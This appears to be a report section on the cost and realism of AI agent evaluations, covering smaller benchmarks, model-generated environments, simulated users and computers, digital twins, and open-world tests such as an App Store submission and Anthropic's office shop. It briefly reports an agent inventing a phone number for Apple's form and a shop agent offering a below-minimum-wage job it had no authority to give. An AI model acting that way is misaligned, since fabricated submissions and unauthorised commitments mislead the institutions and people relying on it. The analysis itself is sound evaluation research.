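Evaluators can greatly reduce the cost of ordinary question sets by asking fewer questions. HELM, a collection of language-model tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues later found that HELM ranked the models in nearly the same order when run with 100 to 200 times less computation. Other researchers reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

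This works because most questions contribute little to the ranking. If 95% of models answer a question correctly, two models chosen at random will differ on it less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% of the time if half of the models answer it correctly. Many questions also test nearly the same thing, so a model's answers to a well-chosen few predict its answers to the rest.

Agent benchmarks can be cut much less. The best method in the survey keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts completed. It reduces the cost by 2 to 3.5 times without changing the ranking much, even with new models and scaffolds. One limit is that these benchmarks are already small. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, so a hundredfold cut would leave less than one task. The results are also noisier, because an agent takes many steps and may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.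 With 200 tasks, these random differences partly cancel out, but with 20 they could decide the ranking, and repeating the 20 tasks to reduce the noise would use up much of the saving. Each remaining task also still requires a long and expensive rollout.

The savings are smallest when the test requires the agent to train models or run long experiments. Hugging Face found no general way to shorten such tests.

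Selecting tasks of middling difficulty has drawbacks even when it preserves the ranking. It removes the tasks that every agent fails, which would have kept the test useful for longer. The score also no longer estimates how often an agent succeeds at the work as a whole. And evaluators can learn which tasks are of middling difficulty only by building all of them and running agents on them. In the budget above, the method could reduce the $16,000 per model to about $4,600, but it would not reduce the $840,000.

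### Environments that a model writes

If building environments is the main expense, one way to save money is to have a language model build them. Li and colleagues state that their ClawEnvKit system does this 13,800 times more cheaply than people, with environments that are as good or better. A user describes what to test, for example ten email tasks of medium difficulty. A language model turns the request into a list of actions, objects and rules, then writes the task, the starting data and the scoring rules. The system then checks for contradictions, gaps and impossible requests, and rewrites any failing task up to three times. The researchers produced 1,040 environments this way for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each.

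The price comparison with Claw-Eval relies on an estimate that a human needs two hours to write each task. At $100 an hour, a human-written task would cost $200, making the generated tasks 2,600 times cheaper. For them to be 13,800 times cheaper, human work would have to cost about $530 an hour. The time saving is much smaller, at about 116 times (1.8 hours compared with 208).

The $80 also leaves out most of what makes an environment expensive. ClawEnvKit's first 15 simulated services, such as email and a calendar, came ready-made from Claw-Eval. They are simple programs that an agent calls directly, without the pages and buttons of a copied website. The tasks are short enough to finish within 20 rounds of tool use. Nobody timed people on them or had a person solve them to show they were possible. In the worked budget, 8-cent tasks would save almost all of the first $200,000 but would not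 reduce the other $640,000.

The claim about quality depends on a language model's judgement. The model scored the generated environments 0.59 out of 1 for coherence, meaning that the task, tools and scoring fit together, and the human-written ones 0.51. For clarity, the scores were 3.54 and 3.38 out of 5. But the model had access to the scoring rules of the generated tasks and not to the code that grades Claw-Eval, which Li and colleagues give as the reason for the difference in coherence. They also write that human authors naturally avoid a mismatch between task and scoring, which is a reason to doubt the lower coherence score for the human-written tasks.

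A better test of quality is whether the benchmark separates strong agents from weak ones, and the results are not encouraging. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 54.9% on the 1,040 environments, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, at 52.4%. Much of that gap comes from a safety rule that sets the whole score for a task to zero, but the two models also scored almost the same on completing the tasks (48.9% and 49.7%). All the models recovered from every simulated software error, so that part of the score, worth 20 points out of 100, does not distinguish between them.

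Li and colleagues also report that scores on the full set and on a 104-task version differ by less than 2% for all models, but in their results MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6% on the full set and 51.4% on the short one, moving from last of eight models to fifth. Chance could explain much of this difference because 104 tasks is a small sample, so the short version is a less reliable substitute than they suggest.

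Generated environments still have uses. A company could describe its routine for sorting customer complaints and get a rough test of it within minutes. Fresh tasks are also harder to leak. Li and colleagues reasonably present the system as a first check before deployment, alongside human studies and monitoring in use. But 1,040 cheap environments may be weaker evidence of how an agent would do in a real office than 100 expensive ones.

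### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Model prices fall quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the price of OpenAI's o3 dropped by 80% after its release, so repeating an old test with the same model now costs much less. But on six of its nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. Developers have improved their models partly by letting them work for longer, which offsets some of the savings from cheaper tokens.

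Longer tasks can raise the cost faster than their length suggests. Many scaffolds send the model the whole record of its work at each step. If every step adds d tokens to the record, a rollout of m steps uses

d × m(m + 1) / 2

input tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step, 50 steps use about 1.3 million and 100 steps use about 5 million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the bill. Under this formula, an 80% price cut pays for a task only a little more than twice as long. In practice, developers charge less for text that the model has already processed, and scaffolds can shorten the record, so the increase is usually less steep.

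Recent tests of leading models suggest that longer runs are raising evaluation costs overall. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness cost about $475 per game, or about $26,000 for the 55 hidden games. That single run cost well over half as much as the leaderboard's 21,730 rollouts a year earlier. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent $3,000 for model use on one research question. A benchmark of 100 such questions could cost $300,000 per model with one run per question.

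Falling token prices also don't reduce the cost of comparing agents with human experts. That cost rises per task as agents take on longer work, because evaluators need more days of expert time.

### Who can afford independent evaluation

AI developers can afford nearly all of this. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. The $840,000 in the worked budget is less than 0.1% of that.

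Hugging Face lists academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists among the outsiders who now run out of money before they meet technical difficulties. One GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. Some public bodies can still pay for large studies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has run agents for millions of steps to find out how much extra computing helps them. University groups can usually afford question sets, inexpensive models and perhaps one careful study of a few leading agents, but few could test every new model several times.

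Outside evaluators who find the money may still depend on the companies they evaluate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was supported by free credit from OpenAI for using its models, alongside grants from foundations and Princeton University. Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month, even for its largest customers, so bigger evaluations needed the company's approval. A developer could make an evaluation it disliked slower or more expensive, though neither the credit nor the limit suggests that the results are biased.

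Sharing results would reduce the waste. Different groups often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish only a final score, which is too little for others to build on. Hugging Face argues that if evaluators published complete records in a common format, reusing them would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. The EvalEval Coalition maintains such a format, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and it offers no calculation to support the comparison. The basic point is still sound, since a second group could study how an agent failed without paying to run it again. But somebody has to pay for the first run of each new model, and the developer usually has the money and the earliest access.

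## Can simulated users and computers stand in for thousands of real ones?

Much of the cost of a realistic environment is human time. A language model can write as many documents and play as many customers as evaluators need, which would save much of that time if agents performed roughly the same with the simulated versions as with the real ones. Researchers have checked this fairly thoroughly for the customers in one benchmark, but hardly at all for computers.

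### From a persona to a full set of files

*Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft generated the contents of 1,000 imaginary office workers' computers. Each computer begins with a persona, a few sentences about its user. One persona is a financial adviser who uses long-term forecasts from Vanguard, an investment company, to divide portfolios between shares and bonds.

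A language model expands the persona into a detailed profile. The adviser becomes Margaret Forsythe of Denver, who has more than 16 years' experience, five current projects, and a named manager, assistant and compliance officer. The profile also includes habits that affect her files, such as drafting in Excel before writing in Word, keeping dated versions of her spreadsheets, and a tendency to over-document.

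The model uses the profile to plan how Forsythe would organise her computer (client work on the D drive, descriptive file names with version numbers) and lists the files it should contain, each with a location, a date and a short description. It then draws up a dependency graph, which shows which files build on others. For example, Forsythe downloads a PDF of Vanguard's forecasts in January 2025 and copies the figures into a workbook five days later. A September spreadsheet uses that workbook to compare seven ways of splitting a portfolio. If the model wrote each file from the profile alone, the September spreadsheet might contain forecasts that appear nowhere else on the computer.

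Finally, an agent creates the files in the order of the graph, so it can read the earlier documents before writing the later ones. It downloads public documents such as the Vanguard PDF if it can find them and writes substitutes if it can't. The average computer has 112 files, mostly documents, spreadsheets, presentations and PDFs.

### A month of simulated work

Another agent then invents about a month's work for the computer's owner, along with colleagues and clients who hold information the owner will need. For example, Forsythe has to update the firm's model portfolios and prepare an investment plan for a new client, Robert Castellano. Castellano's account statements contain a planted inconsistency, with international holdings at 18% in the summary and 16.3% in the details. Forsythe's simulated assistant sometimes sends her data in the wrong units on purpose.

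The agent doing the work plays Forsythe. It plans each week and starts a new session each working day, reading its own log and any replies from colleagues. Across the 1,000 computers, runs averaged 2,272 turns and 8.59 hours. The "month" is the period the agent planned for, not a measurement of how long the work would take a person.

A language model judge gave the agent 71.5% for its work on Forsythe's month. The agent noticed the discrepancy in Castellano's statements, but the documents it wrote contradicted one another. The investment committee had voted to cut the growth portfolio's allocation to emerging-market stocks from 12% to 10%. The agent's spreadsheet showed the cut, but in its memo, the agent told the firm's advisers to tell clients that the allocation was rising. This is a good argument for simulating the whole computer, because a test with one file and one question could not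 have exposed the mistake.

Ge and colleagues mainly tested whether agents could learn from the runs. They had a language model extract lessons from the runs on 900 of the computers, then turned the lessons into a written guide for each occupation. The agent's underlying model did not change. On the other 100 computers, the average score rose from 61.6% without the guides to 68.6% with them, and the agent did better with the guides on 83 computers. Guides drawn from only ten computers didn't help, but with guides drawn from 100, the agent did better on 64% of the test computers.

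These results don't show how closely the simulated computers resemble real ones. The 100 test computers came from the same generator as the other 900, so the agent may have learned patterns specific to the generator as well as something about office work. Ge and colleagues therefore also tried the guides on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. With the guides, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 105 of 220 comparisons and lost 67, so the lessons carry over to tasks that someone else wrote, at least as judged by a Claude model. But a GDPval task comes with about one reference file and no computer to search, so success there can't show that Forsythe's folders look like a real adviser's.

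Ge and colleagues did not compare their synthetic computers with real people's, and they list several ways in which the synthetic ones are unrealistic. Documents look too similar from one computer to the next, the folders lack the usual abandoned drafts, duplicates and stray downloads, and the simulated colleagues mostly react to messages without having work of their own. The tidiness could matter a lot, because an office worker often has to decide which of four nearly identical drafts is current, and an agent that does well on tidy folders may not be able to. Evaluators could check by running the same agents on a few dozen volunteers' computers and seeing whether the agents make the same kinds of mistakes.

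### People in place of the simulated customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* compares simulated users with real ones. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to take the place of τ-bench's simulated customers, following the same instructions. Three people attempted each of the benchmark's 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models each played the customer three times in every task. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, was the same throughout.

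To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, the researchers combined six scores from 0 to 100 into an average, the User-Sim Index. Four of the scores concern behaviour and depend on how often certain features appear in the customer's messages. For each feature, the similarity is

100 × 2 × (smaller frequency) / (sum of the two frequencies)

People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 1.0%, so the similarity is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. People used polite expressions in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o used them in 49.0%, which gives a similarity of about 48.

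Another score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, found the difference between the two rates in each band, and subtracted the average difference from 100. The remaining score measures agreement between a model's ratings of the agent and people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. For comparison, the researchers also measured how closely different groups of people resembled one another.

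| Part of the index | Features compared | People with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Length, politeness, variety | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt, certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
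| Ratings | Answers to a survey after the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style accounts for about 7 of the 16.7 points between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people on the index, and outcomes account for less than 1. Evaluators who only want to know how often the agent succeeds can therefore worry less about this simulator than the index suggests, but those who want to know whether customers will like the agent should worry more.

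A more capable model is not necessarily a better simulator. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from early 2025, scored 74.7, ahead of GPT-5 at 72.4. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored lower still, between 46.9 and 67.2.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent could not find the account and had to ask again. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it had no order number, and later confirmed the order, the item and the refund method in one message. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three. In another conversation, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and let the agent add luggage to the wrong booking.

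The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode", because they supply the facts early and go along with its errors.

This explanation is plausible, but part of the 14-point difference could come from the study itself. Participants were paid to play a role, and someone who forgets the second half of the instructions will make the agent fail, whereas a real customer knows what they want. The study's screening may have biased the result in the other direction. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which people seemed careless, and in a check it rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject terse or confused people, real customers would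 differ from the simulators more than the participants did.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator behave more like a person by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The simulator's effect on the agent's success rate also became less realistic. One prompt tested on 50 tasks doesn't prove that prompting can't work, but adjusting the features that are easy to notice may well disturb others.

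### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

After each conversation, participants answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and how good the interaction had been. Their answers often differed from the results of τ-bench's automatic grader. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that it had passed.

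People and the grader can disagree for good reasons. A customer can't see the database that the grader checks, so they may be satisfied to hear that a refund is on its way when the agent has sent it to the wrong card, and the grader is right to fail it. But the grader also fails an agent that reaches an acceptable result by a route the designers didn't foresee, and it can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. Some of the tasks and their answer keys also have known faults. The figures therefore show that people and the grader measure different things, but not which is wrong more often. People's ratings of efficiency and overall quality were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

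Using a language model to fill in the survey doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the conversation higher than people did, overestimating how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the overall score by 18%. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. A developer who relied on these ratings would think customers enjoyed talking to the agent more than they did.

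### Differences between simulators and between speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied how much an agent's score depends on which model plays the customer and which people that model replaces. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and tried four simulators on all 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the simulator raised the score by almost 9 points, a larger gap than separates many rival agents on a leaderboard. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

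To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each attempted four tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50% of the time with simulated customers. These overall rates are close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with people. The average gap across the difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

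The selection of tasks probably exaggerates this gap. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks into difficulty levels by the results of five simulated runs, then used the same results as the simulated success rates. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. Rerunning the hardest tasks with the same simulator would therefore have produced some successes too.

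This problem affects all the participants alike, so it can't easily explain the differences between groups of speakers.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
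| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The agent did 11 points worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and the difference remained clear after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points, though that group included only 22 speakers of the dialect. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Each of these groups had about 40 people and only about 27 conversations per level of difficulty, so chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about 8 points even with a perfect simulator. The evidence that simulators represent speakers of African American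 Vernacular English less well is therefore fairly strong, but there is little evidence for the order of the countries.

Giving the simulator a nationality had mixed effects. When the researchers gave it an Indian name and said it was from Mumbai, the gap between it and the Indian participants shrank by 7.9 points. Giving it a Kenyan name and saying it was from Nairobi widened the gap with the Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

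Simulated and real customers also lead to different failures. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but 24.5% of those with real customers, where the customer was usually the cause. A developer studying the simulated failures would work on how the agent handles its tools, although helping confused customers might prevent more failures. The figures also support the suspicion that some participants in such studies misread their instructions.

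### The effective number of simulated users

If an evaluator tested an agent with 1,000 simulated customers, the usual formula would give a very small margin of error, but it assumes that the customers are independent. Customers simulated by the same model share its habits, such as its politeness and willingness to volunteer facts, so they err in the same direction.

Suppose that each customer's result has variance σ² and that the results of any two customers have correlation r. The variance of the average over n customers is then

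(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent customers, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. We can therefore ask how many independent customers would give an average with the same variance, and the answer is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. The value of r is assumed for illustration, since neither user study measured it. The table shows how much the result depends on r.

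| Simulated users | Effective number if r = 0.01 | Effective number if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |

The effective number of users never exceeds 1/r, however many the evaluator adds. Seshadri and colleagues' study illustrates why, because its results changed with the model simulating the customer. Running the retail tasks thousands of times would give a precise figure near 67% with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, but near 76% with Sonnet 4.5. At least one of these figures must be wrong for real users, and more runs wouldn't show which.

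Mixing simulators from different developers lowers r only to the extent that the models differ. Many of them are too polite and too forthcoming, and averaging across models that share a fault doesn't remove it.

Ge and colleagues suggest that their method could produce millions or even billions of synthetic computers, since personas are plentiful. A million personas would cover more occupations than a thousand, which would help find weaknesses in an agent. But if one model writes all the files, they may be similarly formatted, similarly tidy and alike in how they depict a lawyer's work, and generating more computers doesn't correct that.

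### Simulating a whole population

Researchers can simulate real people instead of invented customers by giving a language model a great deal of information about a person and asking it to answer as that person would. They can then compare the model's answers with the person's own. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and took it again two weeks later.

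The first version of the study became well known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate at matching people's answers as the people were at repeating those answers two weeks later. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, fewer than 85% of the simulations' answers matched. Simulations given only a person's demographic details, such as age and sex, reached about 70% on the same measure.

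Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper and repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The new version gives the plain percentages of matching answers.

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everybody gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
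| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Relative to the 79.5%, the best of these simulations scores about 92%, but giving everybody the most common answer scores about 75%. Adding age, sex and similar details barely raises that score, so a thousand simulated customers who differ only in such details may be little better than one customer repeated a thousand times. The interviews do help, partly because they contain the answers to about one question in ten, even though the researchers had removed overlapping questions. They also give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

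Simulations can match individuals accurately and still misrepresent the population. The answers from simulations built from interviews and survey answers had only 87% of the spread of real people's answers, and each simulation's answers to different questions were too consistent with one another. In five published experiments that both the participants and the simulations took part in, the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones. The number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so someone who planned a study from these simulations could recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

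Later tests on new material have been less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, with 164 outcomes registered in advance. They gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared this "digital twin's" new answers with the person's. The average correlation was only 0.20. The twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for simulations given only demographic details. Random answers scored 62.9% because the measure gives partial credit for near misses.

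The twins' average answer to a question differed from the people's average by 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues note that the squared error is about what one would expect from asking ten people at random. Their studies had about 700 participants each, so roughly 700 twins were about as informative about the average as ten people. The resemblance to the effective number of 10 above is partly luck, because that figure depended on an assumed r, but the cause is similar. The twins made errors in common, so averaging their answers didn't cancel those errors.

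Simulations look better when the aim is to predict the answers of groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares predicted answers with European survey data using total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. On new questions from surveys the system had seen in training, the distance was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for using the national figure for everybody. The simulation's advantage was small, at 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

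Park and colleagues' simulations gave their weakest results on economic games, which participants played for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The simulations predicted individual choices no better than assigning everyone the average choice, and interviews did not improve the predictions. The simulated players were too inclined to maximise their earnings. A simulated market whose shoppers stand in for people would probably have the same fault, and could get prices and sales wrong however many shoppers it had. Simulating a market is easier when the question is how AI agents would trade on people's behalf, as in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, because the traders don't have to imitate people. Their customers' wishes are still invented, though.

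### Calibrating simulations with a smaller human sample

Simulators can be useful without being perfect. Zhou and colleagues, who documented most of the faults above, still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many models. Their simulators held more than 15,000 conversations, about 31 for every conversation with a person. A developer can run a simulator every night after changing an agent, and can give two agents customers with exactly the same instructions, which no group of people could provide.

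Comparing agents is also easier than estimating how often one will succeed. If a simulator raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the ranking would still be correct. But the ranking could be wrong if some agents cope better than others with vague or impatient people. In an invented example, one agent beats another by 78% to 74% with simulated customers, who volunteer everything, but loses by 62% to 66% with people, because the other agent asks better questions. The two studies can't show how often this happens, because people talked to only one agent in each. The most important open question for this defence is whether simulators rank agents in the same order as tests with people would.

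Zhou and colleagues advise evaluators to use simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then have people attempt a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard ones. Evaluators should report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. If they use human conversations to improve the simulator, they should test it on different conversations.

Evaluators can also combine the two kinds of result with a standard method from survey statistics. Suppose that an agent attempts a very large collection of tasks with simulated users and m of them, chosen at random, with people too. The estimate is

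estimate = H + b × (S_all − S_m)

H is the success rate with people on the m tasks, S_m is the simulated success rate on the same tasks, and S_all is the simulated rate on the whole collection. If S_m is lower than S_all, the m tasks were probably harder than average, so the formula raises the human figure. The factor b depends on how closely the two kinds of result follow each other. Because people set the level, a simulator that is too easy on the agent does no harm. With the best choice of b, the result is about as precise as one from

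m / (1 − ρ²)

human conversations, where ρ is the correlation across tasks between results with people and with simulated users.

With ρ = 0.8, 100 human conversations give the precision of about 278, which shrinks the margin of error from roughly 9 points to 6. With ρ = 0.5 they give the precision of 133, and with ρ = 0.2 only 104. For 100 conversations to give the precision of 1,000, ρ would have to be about 0.95. That is probably unachievable when each task has a single attempt, because an agent can succeed and then fail with the same customer. The formula also applies to surveys. At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found between people and their twins, 1,000 respondents and an unlimited number of twins would give the precision of about 1,040 respondents.

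Each correction applies to one agent and one group of people. A new agent may ask questions differently, so evaluators need some new conversations with real people before they can trust its simulated score. A sample of Standard American English speakers would also give the wrong correction for a company whose customers mostly speak another dialect or language.

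## What is gained and risked by testing in the real world?

Even a well-calibrated simulation contains only what its designers put into it. The alternative is to give the agent a real task in a real setting, with actual customers or an actual review process. Kapoor and colleagues call this open-world evaluation. It usually involves a single long task, and evaluators judge the result mainly by reading logs of everything the agent did. It differs from an ordinary benchmark on five dimensions.

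| Dimension | Ordinary benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed copy of the setting | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large collection | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
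| Method of evaluation | One average score | Close reading of the logs |

An evaluation can qualify without matching the right-hand column in every row. Anthropic's compiler project ran on closed machines without internet access, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was one long task that a researcher monitored and assessed in detail. The label therefore covers some tests that can't affect outsiders and others that involve members of the public.

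### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the steps after the programming than in the programming itself. Coding benchmarks leave out these later steps, which include obtaining certificates, posting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's questionnaires and dealing with its reviewers.

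The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a popular scaffold for long-running tasks. It had an email account, accounts with Apple and GitHub, and almost complete control of a virtual Mac. Preparing this took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees. The researchers also made two dry runs to find faults in the setup, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers with test apps.

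In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish its privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything to Apple, which approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had decided. These checks cost $35 an hour at first, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. The agent cut this to $3 an hour, without any prompting, by handing the checks to subordinate agents and shortening its notes.

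People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions were unrelated to the agent's ability, because either Apple's rules required a person or the scaffold had crashed. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it earlier and asked for help. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored key that let it continue.

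The researchers also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for the real one. They had missed this during the run, and Apple approved the app anyway. The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and a screenshot in the store has visible formatting errors. A grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a success.

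The run shows that an agent can take a simple app through Apple's process with very little help, but not how often it would succeed. Even an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will sometimes succeed on its first attempt, so a single success can't rule out a rate that low. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run also doesn't show whether the agent could have handled a rejection.

How much reliability matters depends on who is using the agent. A company with a release date needs an agent that nearly always succeeds, but a spammer can submit many apps and ignore the failures. If each attempt cost $25 and one in ten succeeded, a published app would cost $250 in model fees, and the spammer would have to do the setup only once. Because of this risk, Kapoor and colleagues notified Apple four weeks before publishing. They see such experiments mainly as early warnings, since an ability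 that appears once under favourable conditions may soon be common.

### A shop and a compiler

Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent found products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people bought the stock and filled the shelves. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. This phase used newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

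Weekly profit, the obvious score for a shop, would have missed most of what Anthropic learned. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeper and its manager, a second Claude agent, were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The designer of a simulated shop would probably not have thought of this case. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered someone a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although this was below California's minimum wage and it had no authority to hire anyone. The manager, whose job included preventing overgenerous deals, refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

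The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and it acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The staff were also unusual customers, because many enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Wall Street Journal journalists also got free goods from the agent when Anthropic let them try it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* treats manipulation and legal problems as the main remaining obstacles.

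Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a test of long, well-specified programming work. Over two weeks, 16 agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000. It can compile Linux, a large and widely used operating system, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

Carlini lists faults that the 99% doesn't reflect. Programs built with the new compiler run less efficiently than those built with GCC, a standard compiler, with all its optimisations turned off. On one type of processor, the new compiler needs GCC for a step in starting Linux. Towards the end of the project, new features and repairs kept breaking parts that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations but didn't fully succeed.

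Reactions to the compiler differed. Users complained that it failed out of the box on "hello world", the short program that beginners usually write first. Chris Lattner, who has created several compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Kapoor and colleagues think people were judging different things. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for general use. They argue that evaluators should state in advance which of the two they are testing.

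It is also hard to say how much of the compiler was the agents' own achievement. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies the claim of autonomy in its title. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the environment. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files, so each agent could look for bugs in a different part. The agents had no internet access, but GCC's source code is public and Claude had probably seen some of it in training.

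### Objections and replies

The most common objection to open-world evaluations is that they aren't scientific, because each consists of only one or a few runs and nobody can repeat it exactly. Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this, but argue that standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic, so a more valid test has to give up some repeatability. They also recommend publishing the logs, as they did for the app, so that other researchers can check what the agent did even if they can't reproduce it.

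This is a good reply to doubts about what happened in a particular run, but it gives less support to conclusions about other tasks. A real App Store submission tests app submission more validly than an imitation would. It is still only one task, though, and its realism doesn't make it representative of office work or even of software releases.

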